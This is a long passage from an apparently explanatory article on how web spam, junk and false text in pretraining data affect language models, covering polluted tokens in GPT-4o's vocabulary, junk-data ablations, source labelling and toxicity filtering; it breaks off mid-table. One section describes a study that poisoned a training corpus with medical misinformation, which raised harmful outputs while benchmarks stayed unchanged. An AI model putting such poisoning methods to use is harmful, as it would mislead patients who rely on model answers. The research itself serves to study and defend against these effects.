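GPT-4-turbo is a useful comparison because it uses GPT-4's older vocabulary, which splits the same phrases into several smaller tokens. It repeated all of the phrases correctly. Its explanation score fell by 14 points, so some of the phrases are probably just hard to explain, but GPT-4o's score fell by 44.

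The usual explanation is that these tokens are under-trained. A model has a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token, and it learns useful values only if the token occurs often enough in training. If OpenAI built the vocabulary from text full of spam and then trained GPT-4o on cleaner text, the model would have had little chance to learn what the spam tokens mean. It also receives each phrase as a single token, so it can't use the individual characters to work out the meaning.

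Zhang and colleagues suggest a variant in which the spam was also in the pretraining corpus but was missing from later stages of training. They observe that models often respond to one polluted token with others, a pattern the models could have learned from pages that list the phrases together.

These explanations have very different implications for judging a corpus. If OpenAI removed the spam before pretraining, the polluted tokens are left over from text that GPT-4o was hardly trained on. If the spam remained, the model did learn from it, though badly.

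There are several ways to test this:

- Give the model the same phrase split into smaller tokens. If its answers improve, the fault lies with the token and not with the model's knowledge of the phrase.
- Compare the embeddings of polluted tokens with those of tokens that never occur in training. *MUTANT* (2025) does this for other vocabularies by adding dummy tokens and looking for real tokens with similar embeddings.
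- Train two models with the same polluted vocabulary, one on a corpus with the spam pages and one without them. This would be the most direct test, but Zhang and colleagues didn't run it.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies glitch tokens, which are tokens that a model can't reliably repeat, spell or count the characters of. Across ten open-weight models, replacing each glitch token with a well-chosen series of smaller tokens fixed 85.1% of them on average. This fits the under-training explanation, but the method searches for the best split, and smaller pieces may make spelling and counting easier even when the original token is well trained. Undoing just the last merge fixed only 37% in Llama 3.1 8B and 41% in Qwen3.8-27B. The study also covers glitch tokens of every kind, not polluted Chinese ones in particular.

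### Evidence from OpenAI's open-weight models

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two models called gpt-oss, so outsiders can examine their embeddings directly. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, the models use GPT-4o's vocabulary with some added formatting tokens. Two analyses of the weights suggest different conclusions.

In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) measured the size of each token's input embedding. About 936 were very small, as one would expect if the tokens never occurred in training, but almost all of these were reserved entries and stray bytes. Some of the spam tokens had unusually large embeddings. Finke asked the gpt-oss and GPT-5 models to translate 50 Chinese tokens with large embeddings. The models recognised some of the spam phrases every time and others never, and Finke concluded that the recognised phrases had occurred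 in training.

The models could have learned to recognise these phrases without training on spam pages. Recognised phrases tended to have more search results on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where they appear in both spam repositories and blocklists for content moderation. A commenter also objected that many things affect the size of an embedding, so size alone is not conclusive.

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) examines the matrix that the larger gpt-oss model uses to choose its next token, and scores each token by how strongly it figures in the matrix's main patterns. The average score was 9.95. A dense cluster of Chinese gambling and lottery tokens scored about 0.87, close to the score of about 0.63 for unused reserved entries, which suggests that the model had hardly trained on them.

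The two results may be compatible, because they concern different parts of the model and perhaps different tokens. Filtering could have removed some spam phrases and missed others. Neither analysis covers all 773 polluted tokens, and Miyashita didn't check the scores against a labelled set of glitch tokens. The results may not apply to GPT-4o, since OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* describes the gpt-oss training text as mostly English.

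### Newer vocabularies

Developers often keep a vocabulary for several generations of models. Zhang and colleagues note that GPT-5 has the same vocabulary as GPT-4o. Willison (2026) cites an experiment in which seven models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6, gave identical token counts on all 31 test texts. GPT-6 probably still has the polluted tokens, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. DeepSeek V4 also reuses V3's vocabulary, with new special tokens, according to the documentation of *tiktoken 3.7.1*, a software library for counting tokens.

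A spam phrase in GPT-6's vocabulary is therefore evidence about text that OpenAI collected by 2024, not about how well it filtered GPT-6's own corpus. Replacing the vocabulary would remove the spam tokens, but the model's existing embeddings would no longer match the new tokens, so a developer would normally replace the vocabulary only when training a new model.

Anthropic changed its vocabulary with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Anthropic lets users count the tokens in a text, and Willison found that one long prompt took 1.46 times as many as before. But these counts don't show which phrases have their own tokens, so searching for spam phrases, as Zhang and colleagues did, requires the vocabulary itself.

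## Effects on knowledge and general ability

The polluted tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary show that spam reached OpenAI's text, but not whether it made the model less capable. Experiments on that question seem to contradict each other. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that junk text can cut how much knowledge a model stores by a factor of 20. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that large models did best on unfiltered web text if they trained for long enough. Both papers studied junk in general, some of it artificial, and neither tested pages that mix spam with scholarly text.

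### How researchers measure the effects

Most of the evidence comes from ablations. After training the models, researchers compare them in up to three ways:

- Held-out loss measures how well a model predicts text that it hasn't trained on. For each token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Researchers average this over the text, and lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so a loss of 3.37 is a perplexity of 29.
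- Benchmarks test whether the model can answer questions.
- Recall of invented facts shows how much a model has stored. The facts appear nowhere else, so the model can only have learned them from the training text.

Perplexity and benchmark scores can disagree. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) reports two models with the same average benchmark score, 56.7, but perplexities of 12.9 and 13.3. Nait Saada and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their filtering experiments. A small change in loss is therefore weak evidence that a model's knowledge is intact.

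The result also depends on what the researchers hold constant. Training a model takes roughly

C = 6MN

arithmetic operations, where M is the number of parameters and N the number of tokens processed, including repeats. If two models process the same number of tokens, every junk token takes the place of a good one, so junk looks bad even if the model ignores it. If text is scarce and computing power plentiful, a model trained on a filtered corpus has to repeat a small stock of text many times, and each repeat teaches it less. The unfiltered corpus then has an advantage because it is bigger. A third option is to keep the amount of good text fixed and add junk on top, which shows whether the junk interferes with learning.

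### The case that junk is costly

Allen-Zhu and Li took the third option. They generated biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Every attribute came at random from a fixed list, so the researchers could calculate exactly how much information a biography contains. Choosing one of 200 cities, for example, takes log₂ 200 = 7.6 bits. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and 2 pronouns, which gives

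16.0 + 7.6 + 8.2 + 6.6 + 8.0 + 1 ≈ 47.6 bits

per person. (The place of work follows from the employer, so it adds nothing.) The name adds a few more bits, and a set of 20 million people holds about a billion bits in all.

The researchers then estimated how many of these bits a model had stored from how accurately it predicted the attributes. A model that narrowed a birth city down to two equally likely options would get credit for 6.6 of the 7.6 bits. They divided the total stored bits by the number of parameters to get the model's capacity ratio.

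That ratio was about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if each appeared 100 times. In that study, an "exposure" is one statement of a fact in any wording, so a single pass through the web can include many exposures to a common fact. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) used a different method and estimated the capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter.

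#### Adding junk

In the junk experiment, one eighth of the training tokens came from the useful biographies. The other seven eighths came from biographies of 100 million other people, so many that each person appeared about once or not at all. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, so training took eight times longer than it would have without the junk.

The table converts the paper's results into approximate bits per parameter, taking 100 exposures without junk as 1. The last column shows results when the researchers put one special token at the start of every useful biography. A dash means the paper gives no comparable figure.

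| Exposures to each useful fact | No junk | Seven eighths junk | Junk, with useful text marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 300 | – | 0.33 | 1 |
| 600 | – | 0.67 | – |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.77 | – |

At 100 exposures, junk reduced the stored knowledge by a factor of 20. Much longer training repaired most of the damage. The model with junk and 1,000 exposures trained for 80 times as long as the model with 100 exposures and no junk, but still stored less.

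The special token reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and 300 exposures then removed it entirely. Without being given the token's meaning, the model apparently learned that only the facts after it come up again and are worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that putting a web address such as wikipedia.org in front of each document would work the same way.

The kind of junk also mattered a lot. When the seven eighths that was junk came from biographies of only 1,000 people, repeated many times in different words, the model stored as much useful knowledge as it did without junk. This suggests that the same casino advert on a million pages does much less harm than a million product listings with different serial numbers.

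The factor of 20 probably overstates the harm from ordinary spam. The junk biographies had exactly the same form as the useful ones, so the model could not tell them apart without the special token. Real junk often looks different from useful text. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) split FineWeb into a cleaner and a noisier part, and the noisier part contained more templated listings, repeated boilerplate and advert-like fragments.

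#### Competition from good text

Other training data can keep a model from learning facts, even when that data is good. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed similar invented biographies with real web text, mostly from FineWeb-Edu. They trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and varied the share of biographies.

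The models recalled almost nothing until r passed a threshold. For a 70-million-parameter model trained on 320,000 biographies, the threshold was about 0.3. A 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million biographies recalled almost nothing at r = 0.3 but 80% of the facts at r = 0.4. Longer training barely helped below the threshold. At r = 0.2, the smaller model still recalled almost nothing after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

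Gu and colleagues explain this as a packing problem. A model has limited capacity, and training pushes it to use that capacity wherever it reduces the average loss most. In simplified form, suppose one more unit of capacity reduces the loss on biographies by c and the loss on web text by w(M), which shrinks as the model gets larger. Storing biographies pays off only if

r · c > (1 − r) · w(M).

A small model still has a lot to learn about ordinary language, so w(M) is high and the model learns ordinary language at the expense of rare facts. A large model has already learned most of that language, so its threshold is lower. Researchers therefore can't apply the 0.3 figure to a large model, but they should expect some threshold. Gu and colleagues found the same relationship between model size and threshold for real facts from Wikipedia.

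Most studies of filters test them on small models, so their results may not hold for larger ones. If a filter lets in more scientific papers, a small model may learn nothing from them, although a larger model would learn a lot.

### Labelling text with its source

Gao and colleagues tested Allen-Zhu and Li's suggestion on real web pages. For the first 90% of training, they put each page's domain name in front of its text. They calculated the loss only on the page itself, so the model could use the name but didn't have to predict it. For the last 10%, they left the names out so the model would also work without them. A model trained with names throughout averaged 50.3 when tested without them, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model.

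With the full method, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten benchmarks. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so the labels reduced the data needed by a third. The method also improved the average for models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and for three corpora. But Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and although the average gain was one point, the changes on individual benchmarks ranged from +5.2 to −1.6.

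Replacing each site's name with a random string gave the same average, 56.7, so the benefit comes from marking which pages belong together. With real names, though, the model also learns something about what each site is like. On a test of everyday knowledge, it scored 60.9% with a trivia site's address in front of the question, 54.7% with no address, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

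#### Later tests

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, tried to reproduce the result with Gao and colleagues' exact method and found no gain over ordinary training. They did find a benefit when they used full web addresses for 90% of the text throughout training. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way needed 60 billion tokens to match a baseline trained on 100 billion. The benefit appeared only when the test prompt included five worked examples (47.8 against 46.7). Without examples, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7.

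Labelling pages with their rounded FineWeb-Edu quality score, from 3 to 5, didn't help. A follow-up study, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that scores given to one decimal place did help, with an average of 47.3 over three runs. Using the address and the score together gave no further benefit by the end of training.

Experiments with artificial languages may explain why the examples in the prompt matter. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, generated text from 32 sets of grammar rules and trained some models with labels that identified the rules. They had each model complete a text without any label. Given the first five symbols, the model trained without labels produced a grammatical text 81% of the time, and the one trained with full labels never did. Given the first 25, the two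 did about equally well (82% and 83%).

A model trained mostly on labelled texts seems to become worse at recognising the kind of text it is reading from only a few words. This is a disadvantage for short questions, but developers evidently think labelling is still worthwhile. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a large open model, describes labelling each training text with its type, language, domain and source.

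### The case that junk is cheap

Mohri and colleagues asked how good a model can get when trained on a given pool of web text if computing power doesn't limit training. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it.

| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with enough common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
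| Gopher's repetition rules | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English-language pages | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb's rules, including the three above | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM's full pipeline | 2.1% | 14 million |

On each version they trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, repeating the text as often as it helped. They later tested models with up to 7 billion parameters on larger pools. Their main measure was the average loss on three cleaner collections: C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of synthetic texts.

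With little computation, training on the unfiltered pool gave the worst results. With enough training, models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered pool than on any of the five filtered versions. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from the billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text. For the 15-million-parameter model, the unfiltered pool never beat all five filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens. Benchmark scores were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

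This is good evidence that the discarded text contains something useful, but not that spam does. The English filter alone removes 72% of the tokens, so most of what RefinedWeb's rules discard here is text that fails a language test, much of it presumably decent writing in other languages. The filtered datasets were also tiny, and a billion-parameter model soon stops learning anything new from repeated passes over 87 million tokens. Mohri and colleagues partly addressed this by using 100 million tokens of DCLM-filtered text instead of 14 million, and large enough models still did better when trained on the unfiltered pool.

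#### Random strings and shuffled words

The researchers also added two kinds of text that were certainly bad: random strings of letters, drawn from a list of 10,000 invented words, and additional web pages with their words shuffled.

Random strings and shuffled pages both hurt the smallest model. With larger models, the random strings made almost no difference and the shuffled pages helped. After about 11 billion training tokens, a 330-million-parameter model did better with the shuffled pages than without them, unless they outnumbered the normal text eight to one. A shuffled page about France still has "Paris" near "capital", so a large enough model can learn from it.

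The shuffled pages did hurt models in one respect, by making them worse at predicting the first word of a page. A model needs some context before it can treat shuffled and unshuffled text differently, and it has none at the first word.

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with a smaller model in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*. They added random tokens to a corpus of 8 billion tokens and trained models with 124 million parameters on it for more than 20 passes. Loss on clean text rose by 0.2% when noise made up 5% of the data, and by about 1% when it made up 20%. Average accuracy on four text-classification tasks was 71.2% without noise and 71.3% with 20% noise.

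One proposed explanation for why random noise hardly interferes with learning from clean text is that the two never begin in the same way. A model can therefore learn to predict one without changing its predictions for the other. The noise still takes up training time.

#### When unfiltered text would win in practice

With a larger pool, a model needs more training before the unfiltered version gives better results than RefinedWeb's version. For the billion-parameter model, this took about one pass through the pool of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten passes through 10 billion. For an 80-million-parameter model, the unfiltered version of the largest pool never overtook RefinedWeb's.

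Mohri and colleagues extended this trend to a pool of 240 trillion tokens, all of Common Crawl before 2023, and put the crossover near 10³⁰ operations. Based on a 2025 model, they estimate that the largest training runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 2,000 times less than the crossover. They also cite a forecast that runs will reach 10²⁹ by 2030, a tenth of the crossover.

Mohri and colleagues' projection is very uncertain because the full pool is 24,000 times larger than the largest one they tested. Their two methods agree on the amount of computation but imply very different model sizes and numbers of passes through the pool. If training makes four passes, the formula C = 6MN gives a model of about 170 trillion parameters. If training uses 600 tokens per parameter, the model has about 17 trillion parameters and training makes roughly 40 passes. Under both estimates, developers with current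 budgets still have good reason to filter, as Mohri and colleagues accept.

#### Pages that support or refute an answer

Mohri and colleagues expect false text to do more harm than irrelevant text, so they ran a small check of how common it is. They took questions from four MMLU subjects, found Common Crawl pages with matching keywords, and used GPT-5 mini to judge whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer. Medical genetics questions had an average of 2.80 supporting pages and 0.23 refuting ones. The ratios were similar for astronomy and college biology, and the check found no refuting pages for world religions.

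They also worked out when a filter helps in a simplified model, where the trained model answers by a weighted vote of similar training texts. If p is the correct answer's share of the vote, and the filter keeps a share t of the correct texts and f of the incorrect ones, the loss on that question falls by

−ln( p + (1 − p) · f/t ).

The filter helps only if it keeps correct texts at a higher rate than incorrect ones. In medical genetics, the weighted share of correct pages (p) would be about 0.92 if every page had equal weight. A filter that kept correct pages twice as often as incorrect ones would then reduce the loss by only 0.04, because few pages are incorrect. If p were 0.5, the same filter would reduce the loss by 0.29.

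The check covers four academic subjects and relies on one model's judgement. The researchers chose subjects with rare keywords, and spammers may have little reason to write about these subjects. False claims are probably more common for questions about weight loss or miracle cures.

### How far the two cases conflict

Different experimental conditions explain much of the contradiction. Allen-Zhu and Li measured the most knowledge a model could hold per parameter, so their models had no spare capacity. Mohri and colleagues' best model had more parameters than its pool had tokens. Both groups found that more training repairs most of the damage, and that junk does little harm if the model can recognise it, whether from a special token or from the text itself.

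Fluent junk may be harder for models to ignore than random strings. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot" (2025)* reports that all four models it tested got worse as the share of junk social-media posts in their training text rose, although the junk posts had as varied a vocabulary as the better ones. These were posts by people and not search spam, so the result applies only loosely to keyword lists.

Disagreement remains about rare facts. Mohri and colleagues mainly measured average loss, which mostly reflects common words and well-known facts. A model could improve on that measure and still fail to learn a drug interaction that appears in only two papers. Gu and colleagues' results suggest that such a fact may stay below the threshold for being learned, however long training lasts. So the finding that junk does little harm to a large model doesn't show that the model retains specialised science equally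 well.

Neither case directly covers false statements. The junk biographies, random strings and shuffled pages don't contradict anything in the useful text, so learning them would waste a model's capacity but not teach it wrong answers.

### What each case predicts for a mixed page

Under Allen-Zhu and Li's account, the harm from the example page depends on how varied its spam is across the whole corpus. If the 30 search phrases also appear on thousands of other pages, they resemble the repetitive junk that did no harm. If the spammer generated new phrases for each page, the model would have more to memorise. Version A, which repeats 15 phrases, should therefore do slightly less harm than version B, although a single page would make no measurable difference.

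The medical paragraphs expose the model to some of the paper's facts one more time. That could help if the paper is rare, but one extra exposure is far fewer than 100.

Mohri and colleagues' results suggest that a very large model would benefit from keeping the page, because it could learn from the 700 words of medicine and mostly disregard the spam phrases. The benefit would be small if the paper is already elsewhere in the corpus. Their experiments barely test the effect of such duplication because, as they note, duplicates are much rarer in a small sample than in all of Common Crawl. When computation is limited, the 300 words of spam waste 30% of what is spent on the page.

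Ru and colleagues' explanation doesn't fully apply to mixed pages, because it assumes that clean text and junk never begin with the same text. On a mixed page, pornography can directly follow a good medical paragraph. A model that learned from such pages would give spam a small probability after medical text.

The effect on loss should be tiny if the spam stays on separate lines. Suppose spam follows one in 1,000 medical paragraphs. A well-trained model would assign spam a probability of 0.001 at the end of a paragraph, which adds −ln 0.999 ≈ 0.001 to the loss at that point and nothing elsewhere. Spam inserted within sentences could affect every word position, and it would also break up the statements the model is meant to learn. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence (2026)* comes closest to this case because it inserts random tokens inside documents, but it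 studies training instability rather than the model's knowledge.

#### Misleading source labels

Source labels were the best remedy in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, but those labels were always right. A mixed page has one address for both its medical text and its spam. If the page is on a spammer's own site, the model may learn from the address to give less weight to 700 words of sound medical text. If an intruder added the spam phrases to a university's page, the spam gets the university's label.

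In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements about who certain made-up names referred to. Each statement began with one of two random tags, and at first one tag always came with true statements and the other with false ones. When the researchers then trained the model on new statements, it learned more from those with the reliable tag.

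The difference shrank as the tags became less reliable. But when a tag was right most of the time, the model still learned more from false statements with that tag than from true statements with the less reliable one. By analogy, a few spam pages on a university's site would probably not stop a model from learning more from pages at that address, including the spam. The analogy is loose because the study covers further training on short statements, not pretraining on web pages.

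Gao and colleagues label each page with its full host name, so a hijacked subdomain gets its own label. If the hijacker uploads thousands of pages there, a model can learn to associate that label with spam. Random strings worked as well as real host names in their experiments, which shows that a model can use the labels to group pages without recognising the university's name. Spam phrases injected into an existing site are harder to isolate because they share a label with the good pages.

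A quality score wouldn't solve this problem either, because the whole page gets a single score. A developer could instead use a line classifier like FinerWeb's to label each paragraph, so that the medical text and the search phrases got different labels. To test this, researchers could add keyword lists to half of the useful biographies in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment and compare how many bits a model stores with page labels, paragraph labels and no labels.

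## Effects on truthfulness, tone and adult or toxic output

A model that has learned many facts can still repeat nonsense, skip its reasoning or produce obscene text. Researchers have studied these faults in models trained on garbled or false scholarly writing, popular social media posts, or abusive forum posts. Hardly any of this text is search spam, so the results apply only partly to spam.

### A nonsense term from scanned papers

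"Vegetative electron microscopy" is the name of a laboratory technique that does not exist. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace the term to two unrelated errors. First, when two papers from the 1950s were digitised, the process joined "vegetative" in one column of text to "electron" in the other. Decades later, the term appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019. This was probably a mistranslation, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique.

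By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the term. According to Retraction Watch (2025), Springer Nature had retracted one of them. Elsevier at first defended another, saying the term was short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction. A corpus builder who relied on publishers to remove such papers would have kept nearly all of them.

Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the nonsense term by having them continue snippets of the original papers. GPT-3 consistently produced the term, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. In one test of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely completions all gave the term.

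Snoswell and colleagues name Common Crawl as the most likely source because it fits what developers have published about their training data. That is plausible, but GPT-3 is also much larger than GPT-2 and BERT, so it may have memorised more. The test also makes the error easy to trigger. A model that continues a garbled paper in the paper's own words might not mention the term when asked about microscopes.

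It's also unclear how much AI contributed to the term's spread. Its use grew in the 2020s, when more people were writing with AI, but authors could have copied it from one another or repeated the translation error. Most of the articles found in an early search had authors from Iran, which fits the translation-error explanation.

#### Paper mills and retracted papers

Other garbled terms are deliberate. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) describes how paper mills (companies that sell fake papers) copy existing articles and run them through paraphrasing software to evade plagiarism checks. The software replaces technical terms with "tortured phrases", such as "herbal language processing" for "natural language processing". The text keeps the structure and much of the vocabulary of a paper, so a quality classifier that favours academic writing may well accept it.

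The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac built the Problematic Paper Screener, which searches papers for known tortured phrases. Retraction Watch reports that the tool screens 130 million articles a week. People then check the papers it flags, which matters because articles about tortured phrases also contain them. A corpus builder could use the same phrases to audit a dataset, but deleting every page that matched would also remove pages that correct the errors.

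Retracting a paper doesn't necessarily stop models from repeating its claims. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model answering confidently from a scientific claim that has since been invalidated. One example can't show how often this happens. Mirrors and spam pages probably make it worse, because a spammer who copied a paper has no reason to add the retraction notice later.

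### False medical text

The microscopy case shows that models repeat an error, but nobody controlled what they trained on. In a controlled study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues added AI-generated medical misinformation to the Pile, an open training corpus, and compared models trained on the altered and unaltered versions.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful completions rose by 4.8% when misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, which would be 10 million tokens in a corpus of a trillion. The statistical evidence for an effect at this share is modest. Carew, who summarised the study for clinicians, gives a P value of 0.038, meaning a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the misinformation had no effect.

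More worryingly, the altered models did about as well as the unaltered ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks wouldn't have noticed anything wrong.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and a model normally gets 70% right. If false text makes it miss five more questions about one treatment, its score drops to 69.5%. The margin of sampling error on such a test is nearly three points either way, so the drop couldn't be distinguished from sampling error, even though the model's advice about that treatment had become dangerous.

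In a small check of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues found few pages that contradicted a correct answer. Even a small amount of false text could matter, though, because it may be most of what a corpus contains on a narrow subject. The risk is probably greatest for rare treatments and invented cures, where little accurate text exists to outweigh the false claims.

Alber and colleagues also tested a way to catch the errors afterwards, by comparing the models' answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, this check caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The check doesn't repair the model, and it works only for claims about relationships that the database covers.

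Checking a model's answers is still useful because its false claims can be hard for readers to spot. The review *Generative AI and health misinformation* cites studies in which models restated false claims about vaccines or cancer cures and added long explanations in scientific-sounding language.

The medical text on the example page is true, so this research gives no reason to expect a model trained on it to give false answers. A page that put false claims for a diet pill beside a genuine paper could lead to false answers, because the paper could raise the page's quality score enough to get the advert into the corpus.

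### Short, popular posts

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues tested whether trivial but engaging text makes models worse. They started from a million public posts on Twitter (now X) and defined junk in two ways:

- By engagement, junk was a post of under 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes. The control posts had over 100 tokens and no engagement at all.
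- By quality, junk was a post that GPT-4o mini judged superficial or attention-seeking, for example because of clickbait or exaggerated claims. Its labels agreed with those of three graduate students 76% of the time.

The researchers took four chat models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and trained them further on junk posts, control posts or a mixture, using the same amount of text each time. When they defined junk by engagement, that amount was only about 1.2 million tokens. They then gave every model the same short round of instruction tuning, which is training on sample requests and answers.

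The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B under the engagement definition. The first column gives scores for the model without any Twitter training. In the reasoning test, the model answers school science questions step by step, and in the long-text test it has to find and combine information in a long passage. For harmful requests, a higher score means a less safe model.

| Test | No posts | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
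|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Long text | 93.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Harmful requests (risk) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |

Reasoning scores were 15 points lower after training on pure junk than after training on the control posts. In every condition, the model had skipped its reasoning in over 70% of its wrong answers, and the share was 84% after training on junk. Xing and colleagues suggest that training on short, disconnected posts teaches the model to answer briefly.

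Ten times as much instruction tuning did not fully undo the damage, leaving the reasoning score 17.3 points below that of the model without Twitter training. The control posts had also lowered that score by five points, so not all of the gap is due to junk.

#### How much of the effect comes from length

Under the engagement definition, junk posts are both popular and short. The researchers separated the two effects by training on posts chosen for only one of these traits. The risk score for harmful requests was 89.8 after training on short posts and 61.2 after long ones, compared with 71.2 for popular posts and 64.8 for unpopular ones. The safety result therefore seems to come mainly from short text. Popularity had a larger effect on reasoning, lowering the score by 16.6 points, compared with 10 for shortness.

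The quality definition is closer to what people usually mean by junk, and it had weaker effects. Training on pure junk lowered the reasoning score from 76.6 to 67.7, but the score returned to 77.6 when only 20% of the mixture was control posts. The risk score on harmful requests was 84.4 with pure junk and 83.8 with none, compared with 61.4 for the model without Twitter training. Further training on posts therefore made the model less safe here, whether or not the posts were junk.

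The study also measures "personality" with multiple-choice questions about how to act in everyday situations. When junk was defined by engagement, Llama's psychopathy score rose from 39.7 with control posts to 75.7 with pure junk. When junk was defined by quality, the score was 25.8 with no junk, 9.3 with 80% junk and 46.1 with pure junk. Scores this erratic are poor evidence that junk gives a model a nastier personality.

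#### What this means for web spam

The results are probably weak evidence about the effects of ordinary amounts of spam. Under both definitions, 20% junk had almost no effect on reasoning or long-text scores. Before any quality filtering, spam pages made up 2.2% of the corpus that Wettig and colleagues sorted by format. The experiment also added the junk at the very end of training, so no further pretraining diluted it.

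Each tweet was also a complete short text, whereas the example page is 1,000 words long, so the page wouldn't teach a model that texts end after a sentence or two. A corpus of thousands of very short doorway pages would be more like the tweets. Xing and colleagues call their work a pilot study and leave open whether text from other sources has the same effect.

### Adult and toxic text

Removing toxic pages from the training data makes a model politer, but it also has drawbacks. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran the first large set of experiments on this in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, training 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered versions of C4 and the Pile. They scored toxicity with Google's Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments that annotators had marked for traits such as insults, threats and profanity.

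Removing more toxic text from the training data made the models' output less toxic, but it also made the models worse at recognising toxic text and answering ordinary questions. Dropping the most toxic 14% of C4 lowered the average question-answering score by 1.2% and the score on biomedical questions by 2.9%. Dropping the least toxic 8% instead raised the average by 1.7%.

The loss of training text, which Longpre and colleagues suggest as a possible cause, can't fully explain why the models got worse. A quality filter that kept 73% of C4 raised the average by 1.2%, while a toxicity filter that kept 76% lowered it by 2.0%. The difference may lie in what the toxicity filter removed. The pages it scored as highly toxic were on average longer and better written than the others, and books contained more sexual and profane text than any other source in the Pile. The filter may therefore have done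 harm by removing good prose that happened to be explicit, but that wouldn't justify keeping lists of pornographic search phrases.

Models trained on the data that the quality filter selected produced more toxic text, so developers can't assume that filtering for high quality scores will also control tone.

#### The case for keeping some toxic text

Most people use models that have been trained further or otherwise corrected after pretraining, so a model's toxicity after those corrections may matter more than its toxicity before them. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that a model trained on some toxic text is easier to correct.

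Their argument starts from how models represent concepts. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in a space of numbers. It has many more concepts than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that the concept is independent of all the others, and 1 means that it shares a direction with one of them. With N concepts in M dimensions, the highest entanglement is at least

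√( (N − M) / ((N − 1)M) ).

Three concepts in two dimensions, for example, cannot all have an entanglement below 0.5, a limit they reach when their lines are 60 degrees apart. If toxicity is rare in the training text, the model may give it almost the same direction as something harmless, and suppressing the toxicity then damages the harmless concept too. In a tiny artificial model, the entanglement of a rare pattern fell sharply as the researchers added more examples of it.

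They then trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of text from C4, adding posts from the forum 4chan until these made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They trained each model twice and tried several corrections:

- Prompting means adding an instruction to be respectful.
- Steering means finding the direction for toxicity inside the model and shifting the model's internal values away from it while it writes.
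- Preference training (DPO) means further training on pairs of better and worse answers.

The table compares models trained on data with no 4chan text and with 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100. The loss on ordinary web text shows how much each correction damages the model's general ability, and lower is better.

| Correction | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
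|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompting | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
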